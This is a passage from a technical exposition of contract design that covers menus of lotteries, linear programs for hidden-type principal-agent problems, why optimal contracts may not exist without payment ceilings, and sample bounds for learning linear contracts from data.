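For every type θ and action a with π(θ, a) > 0, the contract is p(θ, a) = z(θ, a)/π(θ, a). If π(θ, a) and z(θ, a) are both zero, the principal leaves the contract for that type and action out of the menu.

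In the earlier example, a sale is worth 100. A salesperson who works makes a sale with probability 0.4 if ambitious and 0.1 if steady. The program has 20 variables, and its best solution is as follows.

| Type and intended action | π | z for a sale | z for no sale | Payment for a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, works | 0.385 | 34.6 | 0 | 90 |
| Ambitious, doesn't work | 0.615 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
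| Steady, works | 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Steady, doesn't work | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The objective is ½(0.385 × 40 − 0.4 × 34.6) + ½(10 − 0.1 × 50), which comes to 3.27. This is the same menu found in an earlier section by considering only shares of the reward. The program also allows payments for failing to make a sale, but they don't help here because the ambitious type could collect them without working, and they would make his lottery more attractive to the steady type.

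### The earlier route

Before Gan and colleagues found this program, Castiglioni and colleagues had already proved that a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Their proof has five steps:

1. **Cap the payments.** They prove that some menu within ε of the supremum keeps every payment below a certain ceiling. The ceiling is proportional to 1/ε and grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A computer can still handle such amounts, since writing them down takes only polynomially many digits.
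2. **Use only corners.** As in the search for the best single contract, one can divide the possible contracts into regions in which no type has to change his action. Every contract is a weighted average of its region's corners, so the principal can replace it with a lottery over those corners. No type's expected utility changes, and the principal earns at least as much.
3. **Write a linear program over the corners.** This is Myerson's program for a principal with finitely many options. Its unknowns are the probabilities of each corner in each type's lottery. It has only T² constraints, but it can have exponentially many unknowns.
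4. **Take the dual.** In the dual program, unknowns and constraints swap roles. There are T² unknowns, and one constraint for every type and corner.
5. **Apply the ellipsoid method.** This method starts with an ellipsoid that contains a solution and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method cuts off the half of the ellipsoid where that constraint fails, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeats. It doesn't need a list of all the constraints, only a subroutine that finds a violated one or confirms that there are none. This subroutine is called a separation oracle.

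The dual unknowns act as weights on the honesty constraints. For each type, the oracle searches for the contract that maximises the principal's profit from that type, plus a multiple of the type's own utility, minus a weighted sum of the utilities that other types would get from the same contract. Once the type's action is fixed, this is a linear program with m payments and T − 1 auxiliary variables. Each test of a centre may therefore require solving nT linear programs.

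| | Ellipsoid method | Direct program |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowns with 100 types, five actions and three outcomes | 10,000, in the dual | 52,000 |
| Linear programs to solve | up to 500 for each centre tested | one, plus a few more if no exact optimum exists |
| Ceiling on payments | needed, and depends on ε | not needed |
| Running time | polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ε) | polynomial in the numbers of types, actions and outcomes |

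The standard bound on the number of centres grows with the square of the number of unknowns and exceeds 100 million with 100 types. Both methods run in polynomial time, but only the direct program is practical for a problem of this size. If the principal uses only linear contracts, the program over corners is small enough to solve directly, as Guruganesh and colleagues do.

The direct program also covers other problems in which one party commits to a strategy and another, with a private type, responds. Gan and colleagues require the first party's strategies to form a closed convex set, the second party's utility to be linear in the strategy, and the first party's utility to be concave in it. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides how much to reveal about an uncertain fact, and the contract p becomes the receiver's belief after hearing the message. These beliefs must average to the receiver's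 initial belief, which is a linear condition on z. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a randomised strategy before a follower moves, and p becomes that strategy's list of probabilities. Beliefs and randomised strategies are bounded, so z is always zero when π is zero, and an exact optimum exists.

### Checking a solution

A solver works with rounded numbers, and a programming error can leave out a constraint without producing any warning. The designer should therefore check the recovered menu against the original data:

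1. For each contract p(θ, a), check that a is type θ's best action.
2. For each true type and each report, compute the expected utility when the agent takes his best action under every contract in the lottery. No type should get more by lying than by telling the truth.
3. Recompute the principal's average utility from the recovered payments, and compare it with the program's objective.
4. List every type and action for which π is zero but some entry of z is positive.

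For the two salespeople, the second check gives the following utilities.

| True type | Reports ambitious | Reports steady |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The steady type's row matches the earlier calculation, which set the chance of 90 just low enough to keep him honest.

Both rows are ties. Ties are common in optimal menus because the principal gains nothing by making honesty more attractive than it has to be. But if the steady type chose the lottery, the company's average would fall from 3.27 to 2.5, which it could earn without a lottery. The company can avoid relying on ties by offering 51 for certain or a 39 per cent chance of 91. Each type then strictly prefers to report honestly and to work whenever the company wants him to, and the company's average falls by only about 0.12.

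If rounding leaves some type slightly better off lying, the principal can again mix a small share of her reward into every contract and let each type choose. Castiglioni and colleagues prove for deterministic menus that if rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and no type can gain more than δ by deviating, this repair costs the principal at most 2√δ. The same argument works for lotteries because it uses only the agent's average pay and cost and the principal's average reward. If δ is one millionth, the principal loses at most 0.002.

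The fourth check is for pairs in which π is zero, so the principal can't recover the contract by computing z/π. Such a pair represents the limit of an ever smaller chance of an ever larger payment, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 500 per cent commission. *Agent-Designed Contracts* (2024) studies a related model in which the party who takes the hidden action also writes the menu, and a customer with a private type pays. In that model, one can always convert the solution of a similar linear program into an ordinary menu without loss. That isn't always possible in the model here, but a small adjustment gives a menu within ε of the supremum.

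Rounding can make these pairs hard to recognise. If a solver reports π = 10⁻⁹ and z = 10⁻⁶, the recovered payment is 1,000. This payment could belong to the best menu, or it could result from rounding a pair with π = 0 or from numerical error. The designer can solve the program again at higher precision to see whether the payment stays near 1,000, keeps growing or disappears.

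## When no optimal contract exists because payments have no ceiling

A principal who offers a single contract or a deterministic menu always has an optimal offer, even though payments can be any size. If she uses lotteries, she may have no optimal offer, because promising a larger payment with a smaller probability may always earn her a little more. She then has to decide how close to the supremum to get and how large a payment she is willing to promise.

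### Why deterministic offers have an optimum

For a deterministic menu, there are nᵀ ways to assign actions to types, and each gives a linear program for the payments. Some assignments are impossible, but at least one is possible because the principal can always pay nothing. For each possible assignment, the program has a maximum for three reasons:

1. The constraints allow ties, so the edges of the set of acceptable menus belong to the set.
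2. The principal's profit can't exceed the largest reward.
3. If a linear objective has an upper limit on a region with finitely many flat sides, it reaches its maximum there, even if the region extends to infinity.

The best of these finitely many maxima is the optimal menu. The same argument works for a single contract.

The third reason fails for regions with curved sides. Suppose x and y are positive, xy must be at least 1, and we want to make y as small as possible. We can get y as close to zero as we like by increasing x, but y never reaches zero. The same thing can happen with a lottery, where y is the probability of a prize, x is its size, and their product is what the agent expects to receive.

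The first reason depends on the tie-breaking convention. Without it, the low-cost salesperson would work only for more than 2 per sale. There is no smallest payment above 2, so there wouldn't even be a best single contract. This problem is harmless because the payment approaches 2. With lotteries, the payment can grow without limit, and the convention doesn't help.

### Three types and a rare prize

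Castiglioni and colleagues prove by example that an optimal menu of lotteries may not exist. Their example has three equally likely types and four outcomes, and each action leads to one outcome with certainty. The types can take the following actions, with names added here for the outcomes.

| | Big order (worth 1) | Small order (worth 3/4) | Report (worth 0) | No order (worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
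| Type 1 | free | impossible | impossible | free |
| Type 2 | free | free | free | impossible |
| Type 3 | impossible | costs him 1/4 | impossible | free |

If the company pays nothing, types 1 and 2 bring in big orders, type 3 brings in nothing, and the company earns 2/3 on average. To get a small order from type 3, the company has to pay him 1/4, which leaves it with 1/2 from that order. But type 2 can bring in small orders for free. He will claim to be type 3 and collect the 1/4 unless he can earn as much by telling the truth, so the company has to leave him an information rent of 1/4.

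A deterministic menu can pay him this rent for any of the three outcomes he can produce, but each choice has a drawback. If the company pays for small orders, he stops bringing in big ones. If it pays for big orders, type 1 claims the same payment. If it pays for reports, type 2 writes reports and brings in no orders.

| What the company pays 1/4 for | Profit from type 1 | Profit from type 2 | Profit from type 3 | Average |
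|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Small orders | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Small and big orders | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Small orders and reports, in separate contracts | 1 | −1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |

No deterministic menu earns more than 2/3, because larger payments would only add to the company's costs.

The company can do better with a lottery. It offers type 3 a payment of 1/4 for a small order, as before, and offers type 1 nothing. If the agent says he is type 2, the company draws one of two contracts. With a small probability q, it draws a contract that pays 1/(4q) for a report, and otherwise it draws one that pays nothing for any outcome.

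Type 2 expects to earn q × 1/(4q) = 1/4, so he gains nothing by claiming to be type 3. He writes a report if the company draws the prize contract, and otherwise brings in a big order. Types 1 and 3 can't write reports, so the lottery is worthless to them. The company's average profit is

(1/3) · [1 + (1 − q − 1/4) + 1/2] = 3/4 − q/3.

With q = 3ε, this is 3/4 − ε. Paying for reports lets the company reward type 2 without rewarding anyone else, but the company loses a big order with every report. The lottery makes reports rare while keeping type 2's expected pay at 1/4.

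No menu earns exactly 3/4. To see why, let g be the probability that type 3's lottery gets him to bring in a small order. Type 2 could claim to be type 3, so he must expect at least g/4. There are two cases:

- **Type 2 always brings in a big order.** The company then has to pay his rent through big orders, and type 1 can claim the same amount. Its average profit is at most (1/3) · [(1 − g/4) + (1 − g/4) + g/2] = 2/3.
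- **Type 2 sometimes does something else.** The average reward from him is then less than 1, so the company's average profit is less than (1/3) · [1 + (1 − g/4) + g/2]. This is at most 3/4.

The supremum of the company's profit is therefore 3/4. If the company sets q to zero, the prize disappears. Type 2 then claims to be type 3, and profit drops from nearly 3/4 to 2/3. The company could earn 5/6 if it knew the agent's type, so the lottery closes up to half of the gap between 2/3 and 5/6.

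The example still has no optimum if the value of a small order or type 3's cost changes slightly, because the rare prize remains the cheapest way to pay type 2's rent.

### What a ceiling costs in the example

If no payment can exceed B, the smallest possible q is 1/(4B), and the company earns 3/4 − 1/(12B).

| Largest payment B | Chance that type 2 gets the prize contract | Company's average profit | Share of the possible gain over 2/3 |
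|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.6667 | 0% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.7417 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.7492 | 99% |
| No limit | as small as the company likes | approaches 0.75 | approaches 100% |

For any B of at least 1, no other menu does better under the same ceiling. The company earns 1/2 from type 3 by getting him to work, but must then leave type 2 a rent of 1/4. If it pays this rent through the prize, each unit of rent costs 1 + 1/B, which is the unit itself plus 1/B lost big orders. Paying the rent through orders costs at least 2 per unit, because a big-order payment also goes to type 1, and a small-order payment of 1/4 gets the company an order worth 1/4 less. A larger small-order payment would also tempt type 3.

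When B is 1, the prize also costs 2 per unit, so a ceiling equal to the largest reward removes the whole benefit of the lottery. A ceiling of ten times the largest reward preserves most of the benefit.

### The missing limit in the linear program

For the three-type example, the linear program for menus of lotteries has a maximum of 3/4. In the solution, type 2 brings in a big order with probability 1. For type 2 and the report, the contract's probability π is 0 but the weighted payment z is 1/4, so the company would have to pay the agent 1/4 on average through a contract it never draws.

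Gan and colleagues explain where this solution comes from. For a single payment, the pairs (π, z) that correspond to real contracts are

- all pairs with π between 0 and 1, but not 0, and any z of at least zero;
- the pair (0, 0).

This set is convex but not closed, meaning a sequence of points in it can approach a point outside it. The lotteries with q = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on correspond to the points (0.1, 1/4), (0.01, 1/4), (0.001, 1/4) and so on, which approach (0, 1/4). The linear program includes such limits because solvers work with closed sets.

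Gan and colleagues call a type-action pair irregular in a solution if its π is zero but its z is not. A solution describes a real menu exactly when it has no irregular pairs. Any ceiling H on payments rules them out, because z is then at most H·π, which is zero when π is zero. An optimal menu of lotteries therefore always exists when payments have a ceiling.

Finding one irregular solution doesn't prove that no optimal menu exists, since another solution with the same value may be regular. To check a pair, the designer can solve the program twice more. The first time, she sets z to zero for that pair. The second time, she holds the objective at its maximum and maximizes the pair's π. If the value falls in the first test and π stays at zero in the second, no optimal menu exists. In the example, the value falls to 2/3 and π stays at zero.

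Gan and colleagues expect irregular cases to be uncommon in practice but don't test this on data. The three-type example suggests one situation to watch for, where a type who is owed a rent can produce a useless outcome that the others can't.

### Repairing an irregular solution

The repair in Gan and colleagues mixes the irregular solution with a small amount of a real menu:

1. Solve the linear program and list the irregular pairs. If there are none, recover the payments as usual.
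2. Pick an irregular pair. Solve the program again with a new objective, which is to make π for that pair as large as possible.
3. Average the two solutions, giving a small weight δ to the new one.
4. If irregular pairs remain, repeat from step 2 with the averaged solution.

The average satisfies all the constraints because the set of acceptable solutions is convex. Once a pair's π is positive, it stays positive, so the method needs at most nT rounds.

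Step 2 yields a positive π whenever some contract makes the action the type's best one, because the principal could offer that contract to everyone. If no contract does, she can remove the action from that type's list before she starts. She loses nothing by removing it, because she can move any weighted payment attached to it to another action that earns the type the same amount.

In the three-type example, one solution to step 2 pays type 2 a guaranteed 1/4 for a report and type 3 a guaranteed 1/4 for a small order. This menu, the last row of the table of deterministic menus, earns 5/12. Giving it a weight of δ produces a lottery with π = δ and z = 1/4, so the prize is 1/(4δ), as in the lottery constructed by hand. The company loses δ · (3/4 − 5/12) = δ/3.

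In general, the loss is δ times the difference between the two solutions' profits. The solution from step 2 may lose money because that step's objective ignores profit, and δ then has to be smaller. If a designer already knows the largest payment she can accept, it is simpler to add that ceiling to the program and solve it once.

### How large the payments may have to be

Castiglioni and colleagues bound the payments needed to get within ε of the supremum. Scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1. Let F_min be the smallest positive probability of any outcome under any action, and let μ_min be the probability of the rarest type. The argument has three steps:

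1. Start with a menu very close to the supremum. The probability of any contract, multiplied by any payment in it, is at most 4/(F_min · μ_min). If it were larger, some type could earn so much by claiming that contract that the principal would lose money on average, whatever he did.
2. Mix in a second menu with weight δ. It gives every type the same lottery over ordinary contracts, one for each type and action that the first menu uses. No payment in these contracts exceeds some number D, which is at least 1. Each contract that the principal needs now has a probability of at least δ/(nT).
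3. Merge the contracts that get the same action from the same type, as in the lemma about one contract per action. A payment is a weighted payment divided by a probability, and both now have limits.

With δ = ε/(4D), no payment exceeds

(4nTD/ε) · [4/(F_min · μ_min) + D].

The ellipsoid method in the previous section requires this ceiling on payments. To cut the loss to a tenth, the principal may have to make payments ten times as large.

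The formula's limit on payments is far too high to use as a budget. In the three-type example, D can be 1, so for ε = 0.01 the formula allows payments of up to 46,800, while the company needs a prize of only about 8.3.

The 2022 conference version of the paper claimed that an optimal menu of lotteries always exists and that a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. The authors corrected this in August 2022, crediting Jibang Wu and Haifeng Xu with finding the error. Wu and Xu later worked with Gan and Han to develop the direct program and its repair. The main practical result is almost unchanged, since a polynomial-time algorithm still gets within any chosen ε of the supremum.

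### Mirrlees's rare penalties

James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that a principal may have no optimal contract even if she knows the agent's type and doesn't use lotteries. The agent in his problem is risk averse, so if the principal could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed wage for working and he would bear no risk. She can't see it, but she can get almost the same result by paying a nearly fixed wage and imposing a terrible penalty for extremely bad outcomes.

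For example, suppose output equals effort, which is 0 or 1, plus standard normal noise. Working lowers the agent's utility by c. The table shows the smallest penalty that makes him willing to work, as a multiple of c.

| Penalty applies if output is below | Chance if he works | Chance if he shirks | Size of the penalty | Average penalty if he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7.4c | 0.167c |
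| −3 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 759c | 0.024c |
| −5 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.5 million c | 0.003c |

Very low output is much stronger evidence of shirking than moderately low output. So as the principal lowers the output threshold for the penalty, an agent who works suffers less from it on average, and she needs to add less to his wage to compensate him. Her profit approaches what she would earn if she saw his effort, but never reaches it, because without any penalty the agent would shirk.

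The scheme works only if penalties can lower the agent's utility without limit, so limited liability rules it out. A reversed version with prizes still works if the agent is risk neutral. The principal can pay him only when output is above a threshold, such as 2, 4 or 6. Because the noise is symmetric, the prizes are the same size as the penalties in the table, and the last column becomes the rent she has to leave him. This rent falls towards zero as the threshold rises but never reaches it, so there is no optimal contract even for a known type.

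This doesn't contradict the existence proof for deterministic offers, which assumes finitely many outcomes. One of those outcomes gives the strongest evidence of work, and its probability is fixed, whereas with normal noise there is always a higher output that gives stronger evidence. For example, a letter of thanks that a working salesperson gets one time in a hundred can be worth paying 120 for, but the company can't make the letter any rarer.

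### Designing the information as well as the contract

If the company can also choose how often it checks on the agent, it can make the evidence as rare as it likes. Suppose it knows that the salesperson is the low-cost type. It can check on him with probability q, at an average cost of 5q, and a check shows for certain whether he worked. It pays him 1.2/q if a check shows that he worked, and nothing otherwise. His expected pay for working is 1.2, which just covers his cost, and the company's expected profit is 8 − 1.2 − 5q = 6.8 − 5q.

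The company would like to make q as small as possible, but without any checks the agent has no reason to work. The company would then have to go back to paying 2 per sale, which earns it 6.4. So no combination of checks and payments is best, even though there is only one type and the company doesn't need a lottery over contracts. If payments can't exceed B, q has to be at least 1.2/B, so the scheme earns at most 6.8 − 6/B. This beats paying per sale only if B is above 15.

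### Conditions that guarantee an optimum

In 2017, Ohad Kadan, Philip Reny and Jeroen Swinkels proved a general theorem that gives conditions under which a principal who faces hidden types and hidden actions has an optimal mechanism. Gan and colleagues note that it applies to the same general framework as their own algorithm. The three-type example has no optimum, so it must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

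A ceiling on payments would restore an optimum in the example. Very rare prizes also become unattractive to the company if each extra unit of money is worth less to the agent than the one before. Suppose he values a payment of x at √x. To give him an expected utility of 1/4 with a one-in-a-hundred prize, the company would have to offer 625, at an average cost of 6.25. With a one-in-a-thousand prize, the average cost would be 62.5. The company would lose money by making the prize too rare, whereas a risk-neutral agent's rent costs it 1/4 however rare the prize is.

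### Choosing a ceiling

For deterministic offers, the principal can set a ceiling on payments without reducing her profit. Chen and colleagues prove this for a known type. If the largest reward is 1 and η is the smallest positive probability of any outcome under any action, a ceiling of 1/η is high enough. Paying more than 1/η for an outcome that the agent's chosen action can produce would cost the principal more than 1 on average, which is more than she could gain. If the action never produces the outcome, she can set the payment for it to zero.

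The argument extends to several types if we also divide by the probability of the rarest type. With a single contract or a deterministic menu, the company therefore never needs to pay more than 1/(η · μ_min), which is 3 in the three-type example. No such ceiling exists for menus of lotteries, because capping payments at any finite B costs the company 1/(12B) in that example.

A ceiling that costs the company nothing may still be too high to be practical. If the company knows it faces the low-cost salesperson who gets letters of thanks, the formula gives a ceiling of 1,000, because a sale is worth 10 and η is 0.01. The best contract pays only 120, but even that may be more than the company wants to promise.

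Chen and colleagues also study how much a lower ceiling can cost, again for a known type. In one example, a success is worth 1. The agent can make a small effort, which costs him 0.01 and succeeds half the time, or a large effort, which costs him 0.25 and always succeeds. A success sometimes comes with a certificate, which has no value of its own. With one choice of numbers, the chance of a certificate is 0.04 per cent after a small effort and 1 per cent after a large one.

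If the company pays 25 for a certificate and nothing otherwise, the expected payment exactly covers the cost of either effort. Under the tie-breaking convention, the agent makes the large effort, and the company earns 0.75. If payments can't exceed 1, it earns at most 0.53. Chen and colleagues make certificates even rarer to show that any fixed ceiling can cost the principal almost a quarter of the largest reward.

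The proportional loss can be arbitrarily large, as shown earlier, only if the optimal profit is very small. In the construction that proves the earlier result, a tenfold loss requires an optimal profit of less than 10⁻¹¹ of the largest reward. Chen and colleagues show that a ceiling equal to the largest reward never reduces profit by more than a factor proportional to log(1/optimum). This follows from the guarantees for linear contracts, which never pay more than the reward if the share is at most 1.

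The earlier limits based on margins therefore apply here too. They compare linear contracts with welfare, so they also cap how much the principal gives up by using a linear contract instead of lotteries with huge prizes.

A higher ceiling on payments makes a contract harder to learn from data. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for a principal who knows the cost of each action and can sample its outcomes. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows with the square of the ceiling.

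In a particular problem, the designer can measure how much a ceiling lowers her payoff by solving the program without a ceiling to get the supremum, then solving it again with several values of the ceiling H. Each solution with a ceiling is a menu she could actually offer, and she can choose the lowest ceiling whose shortfall from the supremum she is willing to accept.

### Objections to rare, huge prizes

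The first problem is that the company may be unable to pay the prize. In the three-type example with a ceiling of 100, it pays the prize to one agent in 1,200. If it hires a thousand agents, it expects a total profit of about 749 and has a 57 per cent chance of paying at least one prize of 100, which it can probably afford. Raising the ceiling to 10,000 would increase its expected profit from the same agents by less than 1. A single prize would then cost more than ten times its total profit, and a company that might go bankrupt can't credibly promise to pay it.

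A solvent company may be tempted to cheat as well. When it draws the prize contract, it has to pay 100 for a worthless report. If it pretended to have drawn the other contract, it would get a big order for free. Type 2 sees the prize contract only once in 400 draws, so he can't tell from his own experience whether the draw is fair. A public draw that the company doesn't control would make cheating harder.

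The scheme can fail if the agent has even a small doubt that the company will pay. If type 2 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it won't, the lottery is worth 0.225 to him, less than the 0.25 he can get by claiming to be type 3. He therefore lies, and the company's average falls back to 2/3. The company could offer a larger prize to make up for his doubts, but this would cost it more if it does intend to pay.

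Risk aversion is a more basic objection, because neither a trustworthy draw nor a larger bank account would remove it. An agent whose utility is the square root of the money he receives would value a one-in-400 chance of 100 the same as a certain payment of about 0.0006. The prize would have to be far larger for the lottery to stop him from lying.

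## Working from data when the distribution of types is unknown

The methods so far require the probability of each type. A designer usually has to estimate these probabilities from earlier agents, and the difficulty depends on what she could observe about them. If she knows their full types, she can learn a good linear contract from a reasonable number of agents. If she has seen only outcomes, she has to learn by offering contracts, and some of these experiments will lose money.

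### Learning from agents whose types are known

Suppose the principal has a sample of N past agents, drawn independently from the population she will deal with, and knows each agent's costs and outcome probabilities. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, gives the example of a music platform that tries out several revenue shares on a small group of musicians before it changes everyone's royalties. For linear contracts, the platform needs only the average amount each share would earn from the musicians in the sample, not the musicians' full types.

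The natural procedure is to treat the sample as if it were the whole population. The principal gives each of the N sampled agents a probability of 1/N and runs the corner search described earlier. Learning theorists call this empirical utility maximisation.

In the salesperson example, a 20 per cent commission looks better than 60 per cent whenever more than a third of the sample has low costs. If the two types are equally likely and the company has data on ten salespeople, there is a 17 per cent chance that three or fewer of them have low costs. In that case, the company offers 60 per cent and earns 3.2 on average, instead of the 4.0 it would earn by offering 20 per cent. With data on 50 salespeople, the chance of this mistake is below 1 per cent.

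The required sample size is harder to determine when the principal knows nothing about the possible types. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the sample average for one fixed share is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − φ, if the number of sampled agents N is at least ln(2/φ)/(2ε²). For ε = φ = 0.05, that is 738 agents. But the principal picks the share after looking at the data, so she may pick one that did well by luck. To rule this out, she needs the sample average to be accurate at every share at once.

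This is hard because her profit jumps at the corners. When the commission reaches 20 per cent, the low-cost salesperson starts to work, and the company's profit from him rises from 1.6 to 6.4. Each type has his own corners, so a varied population can have jumps almost anywhere. If profit changed smoothly with the share, she could check a fine grid of shares and know that the ones in between were similar. Because of the jumps, accurate estimates at 20 and 21 per cent don't guarantee an accurate one at 20.5 per cent.

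### Pseudo-dimension bounds

In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2025) measure how flexible a class of contracts is. Take k types and set a target profit for each. The class shatters these types if, for every subset of them, some contract in the class meets the target for each type in the subset and misses it for each of the others. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of types that the class can shatter for some choice of targets. A class with a high pseudo-dimension can fit accidental patterns in the data, so the principal needs a larger sample.

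For linear contracts, the pseudo-dimension is of order log n, where n is the number of actions. The upper bound follows from counting. Together, k types have at most k(n − 1) corners, which divide the possible shares into at most k(n − 1) + 1 intervals. Within an interval, the profit from each type falls steadily as the share rises, so it crosses its target at most once. Each interval therefore has at most k + 1 patterns of hits and misses, for a total of at most (k + 1)(k(n − 1) + 1). Shattering k types requires 2ᵏ patterns, which is more than this total once k is larger than a multiple of log n.

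From this, Dütting and colleagues derive two bounds on the sample size, one for all shares and one for a grid of shares. The grid is enough to find a nearly optimal share because, as shown earlier, rounding a share up by ε costs the principal at most ε.

| Result | Agents needed, up to a constant factor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dütting and colleagues, all shares | (ln n + ln(1/φ))/ε² | accurate profit estimates at every share |
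| Dütting and colleagues, grid | (ln(1/ε) + ln(1/φ))/ε² | a share within ε of the best |
| Høgsgaard | ln(1/φ)/ε² | accurate profit estimates at every share |

The first bound can be a problem when agents combine tasks. For the earlier agent who can do any combination of 30 tasks, ln n is about 21. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, replaces n with the number of corners, which is often much smaller. It concludes that both the time needed to compute a contract and the number of samples needed depend on the number of corners. Høgsgaard's bound shows that the number of samples needn't depend on it.

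The pseudo-dimension is of order log n, but the types that Dütting and colleagues use to prove this are only guaranteed to differ in profit by about 1/(12n). If n is much larger than 1/ε, a principal who wants an accuracy of ε can ignore differences this small.

### The optimal number of samples

Høgsgaard proves that if

N ≥ 3456 · ln(4/φ)/ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − φ, the sample average is within ε of the true average at every share from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions or outcomes. Up to a constant factor, it is the same as the number of agents needed to check a single share.

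The proof has five steps:

1. Replacing one agent changes the sample average at any share by at most 1/N. The largest error over all shares is therefore almost always close to its expected value.
2. To bound that expected value, give each sampled agent a random plus or minus sign and look for the share with the largest signed average profit. If no share does well with random signs, no share can look much better than it is through luck.
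3. Make a list of shares such that every other share earns nearly the same from the sampled agents as some share on the list. An evenly spaced list fails because of the jumps. But the average expected reward never falls as the share rises, and it stays between 0 and 1. Høgsgaard therefore cuts the range of shares wherever this average passes a multiple of a small number ν, and also at every multiple of ν.
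4. Within each piece, the share and the average reward both change by at most ν. All the agents' rewards move in the same direction, so large changes for individual agents can't cancel out. Two shares in the same piece therefore differ in profit by at most 2ν per agent on average, and a list of about 6/ν shares is enough.
5. Combine lists for many values of ν, from coarse to fine, a technique called chaining. The coarse lists are short, and moving from one list to the next finer one changes profits only slightly. The total error is then of order 1/√N, without the extra logarithm in the earlier bounds.

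No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Dütting and colleagues prove it with two types of agent. A success is worth 1 to the principal. The first type succeeds half the time without effort, while the second succeeds half the time if he works, which costs him 1/4, and never otherwise. Paying nothing earns the principal 1/2 from the first type and nothing from the second, while offering a 50 per cent share earns her 1/4 from either. She should pay nothing if the first type is more common and offer 50 per cent otherwise. If the probability of the first type could be either 0.54 or 0.46, the wrong choice costs her 0.02, and she needs data on about 420 agents to choose correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the two probabilities were half as far apart, she would need about four times as many.

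### How many agents a given accuracy needs

Suppose the principal wants to be 95 per cent sure of finding a share whose profit is within 0.1 of the best. The sample may overstate the profit from the share she picks and understate the profit from the best one, so both estimates have to be accurate to within 0.05. Høgsgaard's theorem then requires a sample of about 6.1 million agents (3,456 × ln 80/0.0025).

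A simpler calculation gives a much smaller number. If the principal considers only whole percentages, she loses at most 0.01 by rounding up, which leaves 0.045 for each of the two sampling errors. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to 100 shares at once then gives ln(200/0.05)/(2 × 0.045²), or about 2,050 agents. This is the grid method of Dütting and colleagues with explicit constants. In theory it needs an extra logarithm, but this is tiny compared with 3,456 at any accuracy a principal is likely to want. Høgsgaard's result establishes how the sample size grows but was not meant to find the best constant.

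The constant for Høgsgaard's own grid procedure, which tries shares in steps of ε/4, is still open. The paper states 6,912, but its proof uses 13,824 and counts a sampling error once instead of twice. When that error is counted twice, the main theorem gives 24,576.

### Why unlimited payments can't be learned

To choose a general contract, the principal must learn m payments instead of the single share in a linear contract. This takes more data, but a finite sample is still enough if payments have a ceiling. Dütting and colleagues prove that without a ceiling, no finite sample is enough to guarantee a single contract within ε of the best, for any ε below 1/4.

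Suppose a success is worth 1 to the principal. An agent who works always succeeds, at a cost of 1/4, and one who shirks succeeds half the time. One worker in a million also gets a certificate. If the principal pays 250,000 for a certificate, which just covers the cost of working, she keeps 3/4. If she pays nothing for certificates, she keeps at most 1/2. But suppose that one agent in 100,000 can produce certificates whenever he likes, for free. Paying him costs her 2.5 per agent on average, far more than she gains from everyone else. A sample of 1,000 agents will almost certainly not include him, so she can't tell whether the large payment is the best contract or one that would lose her money. A larger sample would help in this case, but the same problem arises at any sample size if certificates and such agents are rare enough.

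Contracts with unlimited payments have about the same pseudo-dimension as capped ones, but the theorem linking pseudo-dimension to sample size assumes a limit on the principal's gains and losses. A designer who works from data should therefore cap payments before she looks for a contract. Menus also need more data than single contracts, since their pseudo-dimension can grow in proportion to the number of contracts in them.

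### Learning from outcomes alone

Often the principal never learns an agent's type. She offers a contract, sees the outcome, pays, and moves on to the next agent. The usual measure of success is regret, which is the expected total profit from offering the best fixed contract to all N agents minus the expected total profit from the contracts she offers. If regret grows more slowly than N, her average regret per agent shrinks towards zero.

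Learning can cost money because the most profitable contract may reveal nothing about the mix of types. In the salesperson example, both types work for a 60 per cent commission, so the company makes a sale 80 per cent of the time whatever the mix. At 20 per cent, the sales rate depends on the mix. But if only a quarter of the salespeople have low costs, the company earns 2.8 at 20 per cent and 3.2 at 60 per cent, so each test of the lower commission costs it 0.4.

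For general contracts, this kind of learning can be very slow. Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed in 2023 that regret can grow almost in proportion to N when there are many outcomes, even with a single type and payments between 0 and 1. The agent may take a valuable action only under a small range of payment lists, and the principal has to keep trying lists until she finds one in that range. If she could see each agent's type after dealing with him, regret would be only of order √(mN). Dütting and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from learning what the actions do rather than how common the types are.

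Two papers avoid this difficulty by assuming that the principal already knows how much effort each action takes and which outcomes it makes likely. Only the agent's cost per unit of effort is private. In both papers, this cost and all payments lie between 0 and 1.

Bernasconi and colleagues allow any number of actions and draw the costs from an unknown distribution. They assume that its density never exceeds some number β, so that costs can't bunch too closely together. Their algorithm works as follows:

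1. Divide the range of costs into intervals of width 1/√N and replace each interval with its midpoint. Under any contract, the agent switches actions at no more than n − 1 cost levels. Only the intervals containing these levels cause errors, and the density limit keeps their probability small.
2. For each contract, calculate the profit from every midpoint type. The expected profit is then approximately a weighted sum of these numbers, and the weights are the unknown probabilities.
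3. Use an existing learning algorithm for rewards that are approximately linear. Its regret depends mainly on the number of unknown weights, here about √N, and much less on the number of contracts.

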